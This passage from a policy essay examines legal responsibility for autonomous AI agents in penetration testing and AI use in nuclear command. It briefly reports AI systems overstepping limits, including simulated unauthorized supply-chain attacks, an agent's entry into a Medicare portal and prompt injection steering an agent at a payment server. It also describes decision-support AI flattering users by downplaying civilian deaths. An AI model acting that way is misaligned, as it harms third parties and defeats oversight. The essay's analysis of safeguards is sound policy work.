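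Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to autonomous weapons, asking who would be responsible if one did something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. Its programmers designed it to make its own decisions, its commander could not control which decision it made, and punishing a machine seems pointless. Sparrow concluded that if nobody can be held responsible for the killing, armies should not use the weapon. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, reply that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance, which they call a "blank check". An American president, who has sole authority over nuclear weapons, is already in much this position, but accepting responsibility in advance does little to prevent a nuclear war.

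Matthias's argument also proves less than it seems to. An operator who cannot predict what a machine will do can still know that it is unpredictable, and releasing it anyway may be careless. The law's rules on carelessness do not require anyone to have intended the harm.

### Two ways to close the gap

Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin build on those rules in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), proposing that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. The people who design, maintain or use the program would have to meet an objective standard, usually reasonable care, even where the law would require recklessness or knowledge if a human had acted. The law often considers a person's actual state of mind so that fear of punishment does not discourage innocent conduct. Ayres and Balkin see no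 reason to extend this leniency to software, which has no liberty to protect and no fear of punishment. They argue that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not lower anyone's duty of care.

This would help the owner of the payment server, who could argue that the testing firm had failed to restrain its agent. It fits compensation better than punishment, and Ayres and Balkin's two examples are defamation and copyright. Imprisoning testers for what a reasonable firm would have foreseen would be a large change in criminal law. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) suggest a more flexible test that would not make the AI a legal person. Courts would weigh several factors to decide when an AI's conduct counts as intentional for a particular legal purpose.

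To prevent unlawful acts, O'Keefe and colleagues argue that in high-stakes settings such as government, the law should place duties directly on AI agents and require developers to build agents that refuse illegal orders. They answer the objection that AI is only a tool by noting that we blame the stabber, but if a knife could perceive that someone was about to commit murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. To establish intent, they suggest, a court could treat an agent as knowing any information it had received, and could infer its aims from its instructions and written reasoning. They caution that this reasoning may not accurately reflect how a model reached its decision.

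Under the proposal, a penetration-testing agent that checked who owned each address and stayed within scope would do part of the human tester's job that is lost through delegation. It is uncertain whether developers can build an agent that does this reliably, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorized attacks through software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

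A law-following model is a poor fit for nuclear command. A military that fears a model shutting down during an operation, the prospect that troubled the D.C. Circuit, is unlikely to want one that judges for itself which orders are lawful. The model also would not object to a lawful order based on a false warning.

### Do people do any better?

People fall asleep, misread displays and attack the wrong address, and AI may make such mistakes less often. In 1979, a training tape caused a false missile alarm with no AI involved. If a filter rejects false alarms more reliably than a tired crew, refusing to use it gives up some safety.

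This is a good objection to banning AI from warning systems, but the shared-error calculation limits it, because an AI that is better than each officer can still make the pair worse. The same AI can also make them much safer if it acts as a third check. If all three err independently and any one of them can stop a false alarm, the joint miss rate falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. But if each also wrongly rejects 1 in 100 genuine warnings, adding the third check raises the combined rate of wrongful rejection from about 2 in 100 to 3 in 100, and these rejections are failures too under the "always" half of nuclear control. So a regulator would need to know how an AI fits into the procedure as well as how accurate it is.

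### Someone always deploys the system

Ayres and Balkin say that human beings are "always the real parties in interest", however independently an AI agent acts. If so, the responsibility gap is mostly a failure to look hard enough for the people responsible.

Finding the responsible person can be difficult. Hanstock imagines a firm that launches twenty sub-agents at once, each with an identity that lasts seconds, and asks who could later prove which of them did what and on whose behalf. Shruti Rajagopalan argues, in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that for two thousand years law has dealt with non-human persons such as companies and temples through human officeholders whom it can "locate, question, prosecute, and replace". An AI agent may act with no identifiable human in that role.

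Better records and a duty to name a responsible person would do much to fix this, at least in commercial testing, but there would still be no person involved during the attack who might have stopped it.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer the broadest reply in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control. They argue that its effects depend on how fast organisations adopt it, and that adoption is much slower than model improvement and slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They therefore think institutions have time to adapt, using familiar methods such as audits, fail-safes and limits on what a system may access. Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, write that people who hold this view prefer strengthening existing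 frameworks to drastic intervention.

The essay's account of slow adoption fits nuclear command fairly well, given that field's certification rules and old hardware, but it fits penetration testing less well. Mythos succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on a weakly defended network, and eight months later the OpenAI models succeeded in every attempt on a hardened one. Hanstock expects the first serious contract dispute over an AI-run test to take longer than that to reach a judge, perhaps a year or two. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), which concerns far more capable systems, calls it naive to assume that the legal order will adapt by itself.

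Wang and Barocas also show that testing a system before use works better for some kinds of AI than for others. A predictive model has a defined task, so evaluators can compare its answers with known outcomes and repeat each other's tests. A radar filter largely fits this description, although real missile attacks are too rare to supply much data. A general-purpose language model that advises a commander has no single task to test, and a small change in its instructions can change its behaviour. A military could start by adapting its existing certification rules to the filter, but it would need a new approach for the language model.

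Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger case against drastic restrictions than against change itself. An institution that adapts to AI has to change its rules, budgets or procedures, and some of those changes will mention AI.

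## The case for adding AI rules to existing regimes

The middle position keeps the existing regulators and offences, and adds a specific duty wherever a control depended on a person without saying so. Its supporters agree that hacking law and launch procedures already forbid much of what people fear, but they want to compensate for the safeguards lost when AI replaces a tester or an officer.

A regulator applying this idea would go through the controls one at a time and ask what a person contributed to each. A coded lock on a weapon needs no addition, but a rule against accidental damage during a test does, because it relied on the tester's instinct to slow down. The regulator would replace that instinct with a duty to set a rate limit. The resulting list of additions is much shorter than a general code for AI, and each item has a reason that a company or a court can examine. However, this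 method finds only the gaps somebody thinks to look for.

An agency can sometimes add AI rules to an existing regime without new legislation. Diallo (2023), in *The US Must Prioritize Use-Case AI Regulation*, gives the example of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which updated its guidance under the decades-old Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender that uses an algorithm to refuse someone credit must still give that person detailed reasons. A loan officer would normally have known the reasons, but a lender that uses an algorithm has to make sure somebody can find them out.

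Adding AI rules to existing regimes is harder in nuclear command. A military service could add clauses on machine-learning software to its certification manual, but no outside regulator would enforce them. Security testing has more in common with trading and driving, where legislators and regulators have already had to replace a person's judgement with a duty on a company.

### The Market Access Rule and Knight Capital

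When people placed share orders by telephone, a broker's clerk could question one that looked absurd. Computers later sent orders in fractions of a second, and some brokers let customers trade through the broker's own connection with no checks. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule. It requires brokers with access to a market to establish, document and maintain controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of that access, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*.

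The broker's software must check each order before it reaches the exchange and block any that would exceed a pre-set credit or capital limit, or whose price or size suggests a mistake. The broker must control these checks itself and review them every year, and its chief executive must certify them. The rule applies equally to orders placed by AI and orders typed in by a person.

Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, broke the rule about a year after it took effect. According to the SEC (2013), Knight moved some code in its order-routing software in 2005, which disabled a check in an old function that the firm no longer meant to use but had left in the router. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code incorrectly, and some orders then triggered the old function. Without that check, the router could not detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more.

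After the market opened on 1 August, the router sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes to fill 212 customer orders. Knight traded 397 million shares and eventually lost more than $460 million. The losses pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

People had chances to stop the failure. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that identified an error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The SEC's written order adds that during the crisis Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made the problem worse. The firm also had a tool that monitored its financial risk, but as Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* notes, Knight had not connected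 it to its order entry, so exceeding the limit did not stop the orders.

The Market Access Rule was written for that connection. It was already in place and fitted the danger almost perfectly, yet it did not prevent the disaster, which is a fair objection to relying on specific rules. But it did make enforcement simple, because the SEC could list the missing controls one by one without having to show that anyone at Knight intended to disrupt the market. In the first case the SEC brought under the rule, Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

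The rule's weak point was that Knight checked its own compliance. The SEC found that Knight, in its annual review, had largely listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A duty to put automatic limits on an AI testing agent would have the same weak point if the testing firm only had to sign a form. A better version would require someone to check that the limits work before each test, for instance by ordering the agent to make a harmless connection to a forbidden address and confirming that the connection fails.

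The case for a rule is stronger for testing firms than for Knight. Knight's own money was at risk, and it still did not install the limits. A testing firm has less reason to install them, because when its agent accidentally enters a stranger's server, much of the harm falls on the stranger.

### The Automated Vehicles Act

Hanstock suggests sections 47 to 49 of Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* as a different model for AI-run testing. These sections concern the "user-in-charge", a person who sits in an authorised self-driving vehicle and could take control but is not controlling it.

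Under section 47, the user-in-charge commits no offence for how the vehicle drives while the self-driving feature is on. Under section 48, this immunity ends if the vehicle signals the person to take over and the time allowed for doing so runs out. It also does not cover someone who deliberately tampers with the vehicle so that the feature runs outside its authorised places and conditions. Section 49 treats the user-in-charge as the driver for other purposes, so a person who is drunk or unlicensed can still commit an offence.

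Hanstock describes liability as passing to the company instead. The three sections only excuse the person, and the company's responsibility comes from Part 1 of the Act. As the law firm Shakespeare Martineau explains, each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity" that is responsible for how it drives and is named in a public register. The company faces separate sanctions rather than inheriting the driver's offences. Ashfords, another law firm, lists these sanctions as compliance notices, orders to put things right, fines and the suspension or loss of authorisation. Criminal liability is possible in some cases, such as when false safety information leads to a death.

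The Act also sets something very like a scope. Under its opening section, whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally depends on where and in what circumstances it will travel. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* adds that the authorisation must specify those locations and circumstances, and that vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

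It is too early to say how well this law works. The government aims to implement it fully in 2027, according to Carrilho, and much of the detail depends on secondary legislation. But its drafting shows that a legislature can decide in advance who is responsible for a machine's choices without treating the machine as a person.

### Applying the model to security testing

Applying the immunity in sections 47 to 49 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 to hacking would add little. A motorist can commit an offence through carelessness, so a passive user-in-charge needs protection. The British hacking offences already exclude a tester who honestly did not know that the AI agent had gone beyond the systems it was authorised to test. Part 1 of the Act would add more, because the owner of a payment server that the agent wrongly entered could hold a company responsible, whatever anyone intended.

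**An operator who answers for the agent.** One test may involve three companies: the firm that sold it, the platform that runs the agent and the developer of the underlying model. The testing firm is the best choice to answer for the agent, because it agrees the scope with the client and decides when the agent starts. It can recover money from the others by contract. To protect victims, Britain could copy another of its driving statutes, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, under which the insurer compensates someone hurt by a self-driving car and then claims against whoever was at fault. If Parliament also wanted to protect individual testers, it could borrow section 51, which makes the person claiming the immunity prove that they qualify for it, so a criminal running an unregistered agent would gain nothing.

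The list of agreed addresses should be in a network filter that the agent cannot change. Malicious text on a web page might cause a language model to attack the payment server, but the filter would still block the attack. The firm would also add a rate limit, a rule that the agent must stop once it has proved a flaw, and a switch that the client can use to stop the agent.

A filter also has limits. Several companies' websites can share one address, so permission to reach the address does not determine which site the agent may attack. A more serious problem arises if the agent takes control of the retailer's server, which must connect to the payment server to do business. An attack launched from there would bypass the testing firm's filter. The client would need a second filter on its own network, or the agent would need a person's approval before using a captured machine to reach another.

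A system separate from the agent should record the traffic and commands, and the testing firm should keep the record where the agent cannot edit it. Hanstock adds that good records matter because a language model may take a different path against the same target each time, while a human tester writes down steps that a colleague can repeat. A report that nobody can reproduce is weak evidence for an insurer or for the engineer who has to fix the flaw.

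Someone also has to monitor the record while the test is running. In Muncaster (2026), *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks argues that compulsory incident reporting will achieve little without oversight of what agents do as they run. Her example is an OpenAI agent's entry into Australia's Medicare portal, which took months to come to light. Palo Alto Networks sells security monitoring, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the Medicare delay supports her argument.

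Each agent and sub-agent needs its own credential that expires when the job ends and traces back to the firm and the client. Sharing one password among many agents is dangerous. Hanstock cites a flaw in ServiceNow, a widely used business platform, that Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni disclosed in early 2026. A single secret used across the whole platform helped an outsider impersonate any user and direct powerful AI workflows. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes lists of common software risks, put identity and delegation at the centre of its December 2025 list for AI agents.

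Most of these measures could go into contracts now, and some firms probably use them already. Legislation would also protect people outside the contract, such as the owner of the payment server, and would bind firms that skip the measures so they can charge less.

### California's AB 316

California has made a much smaller addition with AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Under the law, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". AGORA, a database of AI legislation, gives the full text in *California AB 316* (2025).

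*AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis for legislators, reports no known case of a defendant winning with the defence that the legislature was barring. It cites one failed attempt, by Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. Supporters of relying on existing law can cite the case too, since ordinary legal principles were enough to decide it.

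TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that the bill would stop defendants from presenting evidence about causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. The version before the committee in June 2025 did not mention those subjects, but the enacted law expressly allows defendants to present evidence on all three.

AB 316 stops a testing firm from using "the agent did it" as a defence, but the owner of the payment server still has to prove every element of negligence. The firm may still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, which is nearly the same defence. The law also applies only to civil cases, so it does not change the mental element of hacking offences. It imposes little burden and does no obvious harm, but it falls far short of giving the agent an operator who must answer for it.

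### The British research defence

Britain has promised to add to its existing law but has not yet done so. In December 2025 Security Minister Dan Jarvis said the government would create a statutory defence for security researchers who meet certain safeguards. The King's Speech of May 2026, which sets out the government's legislative plans, included reform of the Computer Misuse Act. DLA Piper (2026) described the stated aim as updating a law that had not kept pace with technology. According to the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King’s Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act*, the reform would be part of a National Security Bill.

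The plans then looked very narrow. Citing people briefed on them in May, The Record reported in *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* that the defence would cover only scanning internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, before confirming that it was real. Only British nationals with a particular accreditation would qualify, about 300 people or 0.4% of the profession, and they would have to run the tests themselves.

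The last condition matters most for AI. It would require a human tester in a new statute just as the industry is handing the work to agents, and The Record's sources said that the proposals did not address whether an agent's scan would count. If the condition survives, the law will need the kind of amendment that the middle position recommends as soon as it takes effect. A better condition would require a named researcher to set the limits and keep the records. Software could, however, follow the requirement to stop at the first sign of a flaw more strictly than a curious human could.

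The government has since described its aim more broadly. In a statement of 9 December 2026, the Cabinet Office said the legal defence would let cybersecurity companies test organisations' security without fear of prosecution. It published no wording showing whether the narrow conditions remain, and the defence is not yet law. A hired tester with valid permission needs the defence less than an independent researcher does.

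### Duties on AI developers

Some lawmakers have placed duties on the companies that build the models. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* describes California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, as largely similar laws that are becoming a de facto national standard for catastrophic AI risks. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, gives their current deadlines and includes a similar Illinois law, SB 315. The Illinois law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The European Union imposes duties on developers through the part of its AI Act on general-purpose models.

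| Law | Applies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Large developers publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Large developers undergo annual independent audits, beginning in 2028 |
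| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Since August 2025 | Developers of the most capable models test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models |

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The EU's code of practice, which developers can voluntarily use to show compliance, lists offensive hacking among the risks they must always assess.

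None of the four laws places a duty on an ordinary firm that uses someone else's model to run a penetration test. A firm that retrained a model heavily enough could become a developer under the EU rules, but few would. The laws directly affect a test when the developer runs it. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to address the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally.

SB 53's thresholds exclude most of what can go wrong in a commercial penetration test. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An agent that broke into a payment server and exposed ten thousand customers' card details would fall far below that, and the developer would probably have nothing to report. Developer duties can make a model less likely to go beyond the systems it is allowed to test, but they can't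 replace a rule about the test itself, because the developer doesn't know which servers the retailer being tested owns.

Britain is trying to reach developers through an existing cybersecurity regime. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill regulates essential services such as hospitals and utilities, and their important suppliers. In February 2026 Ben Spencer, an opposition spokesman, proposed a modest addition on AI (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). It would require organisations reporting an incident to say whether it involved a new kind of failure in an autonomous or learning system, even if they had prevented the damage. In October the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the government would look at reporting near misses and at the risk of AI systems evading human oversight.

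The government tabled its own amendment on 19 October, and Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that secondary legislation and a consultation would follow. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the amendment would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. If an energy company used a model, the model's developer could come within the bill as a critical supplier. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that the bill was still going through Parliament in late November, when the Commons considered the Lords' changes.

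### Cost, definitions and gaps

Smith objects to the British clause partly because regulation can delay the American and Chinese models that Britain depends on, including for finding flaws in its own software. He cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. This is a serious argument against heavy duties on developers, but it applies much less to a duty on testing firms, which gives developers no reason to keep a model out of the country.

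Testing firms would have costs too. A company that can already run an AI agent can cheaply add an address filter and a separate log. Registration, insurance and outside checks cost more, and they would weigh most on small firms, because a three-person security company cannot spread the cost of authorisation the way a car maker can over thousands of vehicles. It would make sense to require the technical limits of everyone and reserve formal authorisation for tests on live critical systems, where the CHECK scheme and the EU's banking rules already require qualified people.

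AI is hard to define, as the Knight Capital case shows. AB 316 covers systems that "infer" from their input how to generate outputs. Knight's router followed programmers' written instructions, so it might well fall outside that definition, yet it did as much damage as any AI agent is likely to do in 45 minutes of trading. The Market Access Rule covered the router because it applies to any order about to reach the market, however it was generated. A penetration-testing rule could likewise apply to any system that selects and attacks a target without a person approving that action. It would cover a conventional worm as well as a language model, so courts would not have to decide whether a system counts as AI.

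Adding rules to existing regimes also leaves gaps where there is no regime. The retailer's testers have no regulator whose rules could be amended, so the new duty would have to go into the general hacking statute or a new law. AI developers are in a similar position when they test their own models, and the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face began with a developer, not a penetration-testing company. Diallo, who favours working through existing agencies, concedes that overlapping jurisdictions can lead to fragmentation and weaker protection. This already appears to be a problem in the United States, where LawAI counts more than 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025 and almost 150 enacted.

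Rules that name a technique or a number go out of date fastest. A statute that fixed a safe number of requests per second would be wrong for most servers from the start. The Market Access Rule has lasted better because it requires controls reasonably designed to stop bad orders and lets each broker set the figures. However, a firm may not learn what counts as reasonable until a regulator fines it. Regulators can reduce that uncertainty by publishing guidance, which they can revise every year.

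Legislators can also let ministers update the law. Section 50 of the Automated Vehicles Act lets the government use regulations, rather than another Act, to change how older traffic laws apply to a user-in-charge. Smith complains that the British AI clause gives ministers broad discretion after very little parliamentary scrutiny, a complaint that would apply to most powers of this kind. A minister who can tighten the limits on AI agents as models improve can usually loosen them as easily, so a rule that keeps up with the technology will tend to be less durable.

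## Whether a human launch decision keeps humans in control

The officials buying AI for American nuclear command and their critics both say that a person must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They disagree about whether that is enough to keep humans in control once AI shapes what that person sees and how long they have to think.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that militaries are adopting AI quickly but not for nuclear decisions, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing than others to delegate them. In China, for example, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch. An article in War on the Rocks accepts that nobody wants a machine in charge of the arsenal, but says that ruling this out does little to prevent unintended launches.

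Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, describes a case where the two positions differ. Suppose software does all the analysis of satellite and radar data and presents the national leader with a confident recommendation. A human is formally in the loop, but the leader knows only what the software has supplied about the attack. Lin, who studies cyber policy at Stanford, finds this "hardly reassuring".

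A person has real control over a decision only if they can find out when the machine is wrong and have time to act on it. Launch procedure protects the decision from impostors and rogue crews, but it doesn't guarantee either condition.

### Where the military wants AI

According to Lin, the public doesn't know how any country uses AI for any particular task in nuclear command. American officers have been fairly open about what they want, though. General Anthony Cotton, who then led US Strategic Command, told a conference in October 2024 that the command was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools" for complex situations with little time. In March 2025 he told a Senate subcommittee that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", while keeping it subordinate to human authority.

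Cotton's most concrete example, which TWZ quotes, concerned planning. If a president asks how to carry out a decision, Strategic Command may need a couple of hours to work out the options, and Cotton wanted to cut that to a couple of minutes. Cotton also wanted help with intelligence reports and tracking the state of the forces, but said the command would never have anything like the computer that nearly starts a war in the film *WarGames*.

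Faster planning with AI could give a president more time to choose. But it could also give staff less time to notice mistakes in a plan, and a president choosing from a list of options cannot choose one that the software left out. Requiring a human to make the launch decision doesn't address either problem.

Major General Ty Neuman proposed having AI route launch messages because operators cannot tell which routes are safe. He also said a human had to stay in the loop because nobody could otherwise tell whether corrupted data had spoiled the AI's output. But an operator who cannot judge the routes is poorly placed to check the AI's choice. The operator might still confirm that the message arrived unaltered, but that is an easier task, and authentication codes already do it.

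Two former officials who worked on nuclear policy see an even larger role for AI after a war has begun. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, formerly of the National Security Council, suggests that a president could use AI to learn which targets other weapons have already destroyed. Vaddi also imagines a president approving "option 1A" as a whole, after which autonomous weapons already in the region find their targets. No American nuclear delivery system works like this today. Chris McGuire, who worked on the same issues at the State Department and the White House, insists that a human must make the initial decision to use nuclear weapons but expects delegation after that, so human control may be limited to that first decision.

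AI can predict when a missile part will fail, or plot a cruise missile's flight path long before any conflict. Lin considers such uses lower-risk because people have time to review the results, can tell whether they are good, and can contain a failure. Missile warning has almost none of these advantages.

### Shanahan and the information environment

Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general, ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In 2019 he told an audience at Georgetown University that they would find "no stronger proponent" of military AI, but he made an exception for nuclear command and control (Breaking Defense, *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control*, 2019).

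By September 2026 Shanahan was more worried about the information used in nuclear decisions than about AI with launch authority. Much of that information comes from conventional systems that use AI. An error in one system can spread to others, and by the time it reaches the leader, nobody may remember that it began with an AI model. A year earlier, Shanahan had proposed a partial remedy, requiring staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

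Shanahan also warned of "epistemic capture", a problem that advanced AI models add to automation bias and that Shanahan considers more insidious. It is best understood as a broader dependence, in which AI has supplied so much of a person's picture of the world that they have nothing independent to compare an output with. An officer with automation bias might accept a wrong radar classification even though another screen contradicts it. An officer subject to epistemic capture would have learned what the enemy wants, which signs to look for and which responses are reasonable from the same family of models that produced the classification, so the error would fit what they already believed. Warning the first officer to be sceptical might help, but the second would need another source of information.

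AI can also mislead people by agreeing with them. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* lists this as one way such systems fail and gives the example of software that plays down expected civilian deaths because an accurate figure would complicate the mission. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that AI can overwhelm leaders with information and worsen their blind spots.

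Leaders who have seen many fakes may also make the opposite error and dismiss a true warning, which would be a failure of the "always" half of nuclear control. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said in August 2026 that opponents with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026).

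Something close to Shanahan's scenario happened outside nuclear command in the spring of 2026. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) relays a CNN report that an analyst at Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report. The intelligence report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports that the operation nearly went ahead.

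No rule about nuclear launch applied, because no nuclear weapon was involved and people made every formal decision. The incident is good evidence that a false report from a general-purpose model can get past enough human readers to set military forces moving against a nuclear power. It is weaker evidence about nuclear war, which would have required several more decisions by people on both sides. Bad intelligence has also prompted military action many times without AI.

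The strike on an elementary school in Minab during the 2026 war with Iran is harder to interpret. It killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, and Agahi treats it as a warning about AI-generated assessments. But according to Air Force Times, sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. A human planner using outdated intelligence could make the same mistake just as easily. AI may have contributed by increasing the pace, because targeting software helped the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first day. The military has many people to share the work of checking targets, but it was still unclear whether anyone had verified this one.

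### False alarms in 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian warning command, showed a large Soviet missile attack because training data had got into a live computer. Officers called a threat conference, and fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, the latter without him aboard. Duty staff contacted the radar and satellite sites directly, found that none had detected any missiles, and ended the alert within minutes.

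Lin argues that an AI told to combine all the early-warning data would "almost certainly" have mistaken the training tape for a real attack, because a good tape imitates everything the sensors would report. That depends on where the AI gets its data. The tape put false data into the computer behind the displays but did not affect the sensor sites. An AI that read from that computer would have received the false data, while one connected to the sites would have received the same information that the officers got by phone, which showed no attack. The incident is better evidence for keeping a data source that such an error can't affect than for the superiority of human judgement.

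A failing 46-cent computer chip caused the false alarms of 3 and 6 June 1980. NORAD constantly sent other command posts test messages that gave the number of incoming missiles as zero, and the chip began to replace some of the zeros with twos. Displays at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers noticed that the displays at different command posts did not agree, and NORAD confirmed that its sensors had detected nothing.

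People handled this well, but a standard error check on the line would have caught the fault sooner. So the case does not show that humans are better than machines at spotting false alarms, and if anything it supports calls for better software in the warning system.

The response to the 1983 alarm depended more on one man's judgement. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for the heat of rocket engines. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported the warning as a false alarm. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand*, Petrov knew that the system had been rushed into service and doubted that the United States would start a war with five missiles. Ground radars had not confirmed the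 launches, though at first it was too early for them to do so.

Petrov had no authority to launch anything. His superiors might well have waited for radar confirmation even if he had passed on the warning as real, so it goes too far to say that he alone prevented a nuclear war. Much of the story also rests on his own later account, in which he was far from certain. But the case does show that an officer can reject a high-confidence warning for a reason outside the machine's data. Petrov thought that five missiles would be a strange first strike, a consideration nobody had programmed into the satellites.

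A modern AI system could be given that reasoning, and might apply it more consistently than a frightened officer. But Petrov also doubted the warning because he knew the system was unreliable. Users of a warning model that has been right for ten years will have less reason to question it when it is wrong. More accurate software therefore produces fewer false alarms, but may also make it less likely that someone stops the next one.

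These three cases cannot show how often people catch false alarms, because if officers had failed in any of them, there might have been no later study.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation (radar-homing) missile, apparently aimed at the battery itself. The Tornado was not sending the radio signal that would have identified it as friendly. The Patriot crew had little time, accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen.

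On 2 April 2003, a Patriot system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that officers ordered the launchers brought to a ready state, and that the system then fired because it was in automatic mode. The officers apparently thought they could still choose whether to fire. The missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

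The Patriot cases are the best real evidence that trained military crews can accept a deadly machine error. They also suggest that human approval is not a single, clear event, because the second shooting depended on a setting that people had chosen earlier. A US nuclear launch requires many more deliberate steps than firing a Patriot, so the same accident could not happen with an intercontinental missile.

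The comparison with nuclear warning is limited in other ways. Patriot crews had seconds, usually relied on one radar and were personally under threat, whereas missile warning officers have minutes, more than one kind of sensor and a conference with colleagues. Patriot batteries also engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in that war, so a crew that distrusted every warning would have put other lives at risk. The Patriot of 2003 ran on conventional software, but the shootings show how people under pressure respond to a machine's output, whether or not the machine uses machine learning.

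### Experiments on people who receive AI advice

In the largest experiment on this question, "Bending the Automation Bias Curve" (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Some participants then received advice that supposedly came from a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answers. The researchers also varied how thoroughly they said the adviser had been tested.

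People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, a tendency called algorithm aversion. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the adviser's described competence also affected trust.

This suggests that a short introductory course on AI could be worse than none if it turns officers' suspicion into overconfidence. But Horowitz and Kahn measured how much people already knew and did not assign them to training, so the result may be due to something associated with knowledge, such as education or caution. Their participants were also members of the public who were not facing a war. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects automation bias to decline as people gain experience with AI.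 The Patriot crews give some reason to doubt this, since they operated their system professionally. People who practice with a system that nearly always works may learn to operate it but not when to distrust it.

A smaller set of experiments by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, "Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill" (2024), came closer to a life-or-death decision. In a simulated drone task, participants viewed images, then decided whether a target was an enemy or a civilian and whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants usually reversed their decisions when it disagreed. Their accuracy fell from about 70% for first answers to about 50% for final answers.

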